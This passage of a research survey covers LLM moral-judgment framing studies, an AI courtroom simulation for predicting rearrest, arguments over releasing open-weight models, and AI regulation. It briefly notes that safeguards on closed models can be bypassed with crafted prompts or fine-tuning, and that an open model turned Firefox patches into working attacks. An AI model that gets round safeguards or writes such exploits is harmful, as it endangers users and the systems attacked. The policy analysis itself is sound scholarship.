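The Reddit study gives less support to a sharp divide between open and closed models. Two of its four models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are large open-weight models. A new point of view changed 27% and 30% of their verdicts, compared with 17% for GPT-4.1 and 23% for Claude 3.7, the two closed models. But when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions to a different part of the prompt, GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of the four models, and Claude 3.7 changed 11%, the fewest.

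The two studies also differ on whether step-by-step reasoning helps. Elkins and Chun found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 had an SVI of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary version, though other models improved less. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found them no more stable than ordinary ones. Perhaps reasoning helps a model understand the word "not" but doesn't help it decide who is to blame in a quarrel.

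*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) addresses the scoring problem. In a yes-or-no question, the moral verdict, the word "yes" and its position in the prompt are tied together, so reversing the question can't show which of them influenced the model. Huang varied them separately in 1.35 million trials, with 20 dilemmas and ten leading models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models seemed consistent when Huang only reversed the question, but the fuller test revealed a bias toward one verdict. Reversing the question can therefore miss a bias as well as exaggerate one, and a low SVI is weaker evidence of settled judgment than it appears.

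Huang also let models answer in their own words and had a second model record each decision. Recorders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. In the companion paper, an AI judge matched the human coding 81% of the time but never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. AI judges may be good at recording clear decisions but poor at identifying answers that don't contain one, which would reconcile the two results.

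### Predicting who will be rearrested

The predictions in Chun and Elkins's work on criminal justice can be checked against data on whom the police arrested again. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab funded a $60,000 project on predicting reoffending by young people. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) probably reports the project's main results, since it covers the same subject and Yong Suk Lee works at Notre Dame. The three authors contributed equally.

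Their title refers to a juvenile courtroom, but they describe the people in the data as young adults. The 1,412 cases come from a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. Each case includes details of the person's education, family, drug use and criminal history. The task is to predict whether the police will arrest each person again within three years. Arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending because they also depend on whom the police watch.

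In AgenticSimLaw, language models play a prosecutor, a defense lawyer and a judge. The lawyers take turns giving an opening statement, a rebuttal and a closing argument, and each writes a private plan before speaking. After each pair of speeches, the judge privately records a prediction, the reasons for it and a confidence level. The judge delivers the verdict in the seventh turn. The program saves everything, including the private plans, so a person can trace how the prediction changed.

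The debate did little to improve accuracy. About 72% of the people in the data were not rearrested, so always predicting "no" would be right about 72% of the time. In the courtroom debate, the best model was right in 76% of cases. The best result from a single short prompt was 77%, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, also reached 76%. Chun and colleagues ran only 100 simulations per model, too few to distinguish 76% from 72% with any confidence. They call the gain over the best simple prompt "negligible", although a debate used at least 11 times as much text as a prompt that asked one model to reason step by step.

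They argue that the benefit is steadier performance, because F1 scores varied half as much from model to model in the courtroom as with the simple prompt. A model's F1 score is zero if it never correctly identifies anyone who was rearrested. They also claim that accuracy and F1 were more strongly correlated in the debates, but in the scores they print, the correlation is about 0.9 for the six models listed under the simple prompt and about 0.3 for the seven listed under the debate. The tables omit more than half of the 16 models, so the full data might support the claim.

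The transcripts are the system's clearest advantage over a statistical model, which gives a prediction without an argument. But Chun and colleagues warn that a transcript, though plausible, may not faithfully describe how the system reached its verdict. They also found that the models' stated confidence did not correspond to their accuracy. They have not rigorously tested whether the predictions disadvantage people by race, gender or income, and they say courts should not use the system for sentencing, probation or parole.

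## Arguments about open-source AI and regulation, and work with public bodies

Elkins and Chun could run some of the models in their framing audits on local machines because the developers had published them for anyone to download. Both have also argued that developers should be free to publish models this way. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) makes this case. It is a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field, and Chun and Elkins are two of its 24 authors. The paper does not list individual contributions, and it includes a disclaimer that the authors do not all share every view in it. On his CV, Chun lists it as an oral presentation in the "top 2%", under the title of a longer follow-up.

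The work began at a workshop of Meta's Open Innovation AI Research Community. Meta provided travel grants and logistical help but, according to the acknowledgments, had no editorial input. Meta was releasing its own Llama models for download at the time, so the conclusion suited its business. The workshop probably also led to some of Chun's later collaborations. His co-authors included Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford, who later compared AI laws with Chun and Elkins, and Yong Suk Lee, who worked with them on the courtroom simulation. Other co-authors came from Berklee and Louisiana State, two of the partner institutions in Archival Intelligence.

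### Open weights and open source

Anyone can run an open-weight model from its published weights (trained parameters), but users of a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, can only send requests to a company's servers. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, so that others can study or reproduce them. Few well-known models meet that standard. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable "open" releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

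Eiras and colleagues use "open source" loosely, but their openness scale grades each part of a model separately. Code runs from C1 to C5 and data from D1 to D5, with weights counted as data. The lowest grade means the developer released nothing, and the highest means a release without restrictions. The grades in between depend mostly on the license, which earns a point for each of five permissions:

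- using the component for research;
- using it commercially;
- modifying it freely;
- holding copyright in derivative works;
- releasing those works under a different license.

D2 is for data or weights that people can reach only through a paid service.

They graded 40 models released between 2019 and 2023, chosen mainly for their user ratings, citations and downloads. These are the grades for four of them:

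| Model | Code for initial training | Data for initial training | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | C1 | D1 | D2 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | C1 | D1 | D3 |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral AI) | C1 | D1 | D5 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | C5 | D5 | D5 |

Mistral-7B's weights get the top grade even though Mistral published neither the code nor the data used to produce them. Across the 40 models, the weights and the code for running them were fairly evenly split between open and closed. Developers were much more secretive about training data and safety tests. The scale measures what people may use, not how much a developer explains. Falcon and GPT-4 both get C1 for training code, although Falcon's developers described its training in detail and OpenAI did not.

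### The case for responsible release

The argument has five main premises:

1. In the near and middle term, developers will scale up existing technology without a radical jump in what it can do. Models of this kind do not yet pose a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. Open release has benefits that closed access can't match. Researchers can study how a model works inside, companies can keep control of their data, and people can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected.
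3. Closed models share most of the dangers. Users can get around their safeguards with carefully worded prompts or further training, and weights can leak, as Mistral's did through an early customer.
4. Whether a model causes harm depends on more than the model. Someone who wants to make a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, and may find the same instructions on the web.
5. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by disclosing their data, testing models before release and auditing their security.

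Eiras and colleagues conclude that developers should be free to release their models and encouraged to do so. They oppose forcing companies to release models, because companies need to earn back the cost of building them.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Eiras and colleagues themselves cite studies in which closed models usually had fewer safety problems. A company that learns a prompt defeats its safeguards can change the model or ban the user, but nobody can do that to a copy on a private computer. The Mistral leak shows that a company can lose control of closed weights, but not that giving up control on purpose is safe.

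### Weights that nobody can recall

Eiras and colleagues accept that a released model "cannot be rolled back". A developer can tighten the license, but malicious users will ignore it. They propose that developers and hosting sites follow responsible release policies, which can stop a dangerous release but can't help with a danger discovered afterward. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how well developers can test a model beforehand. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that such tests only partly show how models behave in the real world.

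Mistakes also do more harm as models improve. The ICML paper deals with this by limiting its argument to near- and mid-term models and calling for a new assessment if technology changes unexpectedly. The longer version, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), also supports releasing future systems with far greater abilities, although it calls the debate about such systems highly speculative. It argues that openness would help more researchers work on making these systems safe and would prevent a few organizations from holding all the power. The second point assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The paper also argues that the law should punish misuse without holding developers liable for it, unless they built the model to encourage misuse.

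Open models are now only months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The ICML paper predicted that the gap would narrow significantly, but Raschka's figures don't show a steady trend, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Even a constant gap supports the objection, because if a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an open model that nobody can recall will probably have it within months.

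Those months can be useful to defenders, who may have longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the best open-weight model in that field, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. But a model that is behind can still be harmful. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

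Criminals are using such models too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with either "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to AI services. It says the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses and gain no new abilities from their tools. This partly supports the fourth premise, since the attackers already had other means, and the resold access shows that keeping a model closed doesn't always keep it from criminals. But the premise doesn't account for the lower cost, which may let an attacker who could already break into one company afford to try hundreds.

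This weakens the ICML paper's general recommendation. The case for releasing a small translation model is much stronger than the case for releasing one that can write attacks on a browser. But none of this shows that governments should ban open weights, an option that Mozilla says Washington debated and rejected in the summer of 2026.

### Consent and training data

Humanities scholars have raised a different objection that applies even if nobody misuses a model. In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) write that "openness is not an easy fix". They advise researchers to ask whose knowledge a dataset or model is meant to represent, whether they have permission to use it, and whether their work could cause harm later.

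Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. This conflicts with the ICML paper's advice to publish training data. Eiras and colleagues want models to serve neglected languages, but their openness scale counts every restriction as a loss of openness, whatever its purpose, so such a license would probably lose points for the terms that protect those communities. Chun and Elkins may face the same conflict with the Creole and Cajun French material in Archival Intelligence.

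### Why open weights may not be enough

People who are allowed to use an open-weight model often can't do much with it. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out that a large model needs expensive hardware each time it answers a question, while ordinary open-source software costs little to run. Companies also keep private much of what makes a model useful, including the methods and user feedback used to improve it after initial training. A company can also stop releasing open-weight models at any time. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 would be the last Llama model and that Meta was turning to closed models. Meta seems to have changed course since, because Lambert's October 2026 lecture lists its Muse models as open-weight, but users had no say in either decision.

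They propose "public AI", which treats AI as infrastructure, like libraries or water. Governments would help pay to run and improve open models as well as to train them. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities and national laboratories, would host the models, and private companies would make commitments on openness and safety. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility already uses donated computing power to give people free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus.

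Tan and colleagues answer several objections, including that public projects are slow and that special interests can take them over. They reply that public institutions also produced GPS and the internet, but these are selected successes, and their own European example is less encouraging. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, has more than 10 million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, but they call the quality of its models "unremarkable" compared with Qwen or DeepSeek. The nonprofit LAION, which trained its models on public supercomputers, supports their case better. Its audio model had 14 million downloads a month in early 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular small Llama model.

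Public AI would give more people access to models, but it wouldn't make released weights easier to recall. Tan and colleagues are also more critical of open models than the ICML paper was, writing that these models are often less safe than closed ones because safety work needs steady funding. Elkins is an author of both papers. Chun's CV lists the public AI paper among his publications, as a 2025 workshop talk, but he is not one of the eight authors credited in the ICML 2026 proceedings. Unless an earlier version credits him, the paper is better described as Elkins's work than as his.

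### Three approaches to regulation

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), which compares AI laws, credits Chun with the material on China and, jointly with Elkins, the material on the United States. Schroeder de Witt wrote about the European Union.

The EU's AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, puts strict requirements on high-risk systems, and leaves most low-risk ones alone. General-purpose models face extra rules if their training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers of open models get exemptions, but not from these extra rules. The paper wrongly says that the Act prohibits systems that produce deepfakes. The Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, as the ICML paper reports.

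The United States relied on existing agencies. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, with many due in less than a year. Chun and colleagues contrast this permissive approach with the EU's emphasis on prevention.

Chun and colleagues place China between the two. Its rules look strict, since companies must register models and pass security assessments, but officials enforce them loosely against small firms to protect innovation. As evidence that registration slows development, they note that China had registered only 546 models by March 2024, while the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 500,000. This is a poor comparison because Hugging Face counts every variant that anyone uploads, including hobbyists' experiments.

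Chun and colleagues wrote much of the paper while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was considering SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. The abstract describes the bill as pending, but a later section reports that Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected to rules based on a model's size and computing power rather than on how people use it.

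The American part of the paper went out of date first. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Chun and his colleagues had praised the order as quick to put into practice, but it was also easy to cancel because it needed no vote in Congress. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not include SB 1047's annual audits. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. China was drafting a comprehensive AI law, which Chun and his colleagues expected in 2024 or 2025, but did not pass one in either year.

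### The Modern Language Association team at NIST

In response to Biden's order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, set up the US AI Safety Institute in early 2024. NIST also brought companies, universities and nonprofits into a consortium to help develop ways of testing AI and managing its risks. The institute continued after the order ended, and in 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

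The consortium includes the Modern Language Association (MLA), a professional body for scholars of language and literature that, by Chun's count, has 25,000 members. Its presence gives humanities scholars a voice in work that engineers usually lead. Kenyon College says Chun "co-leads" the MLA team. His CV lists him as its principal investigator, while another Kenyon page lists Elkins, so "co-lead" fits the three accounts best. Chun represents a member organization, though his CV places the role "at the US AI Safety Institute", which could suggest a government job.

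The only activity he lists is "red/blue team testing" of language models. In security work, a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. This is close to Chun's earlier work in internet security. His and the college's accounts establish that he has a role, but neither he nor the college names a model that the MLA team tested, a weakness it found or a NIST document it influenced.
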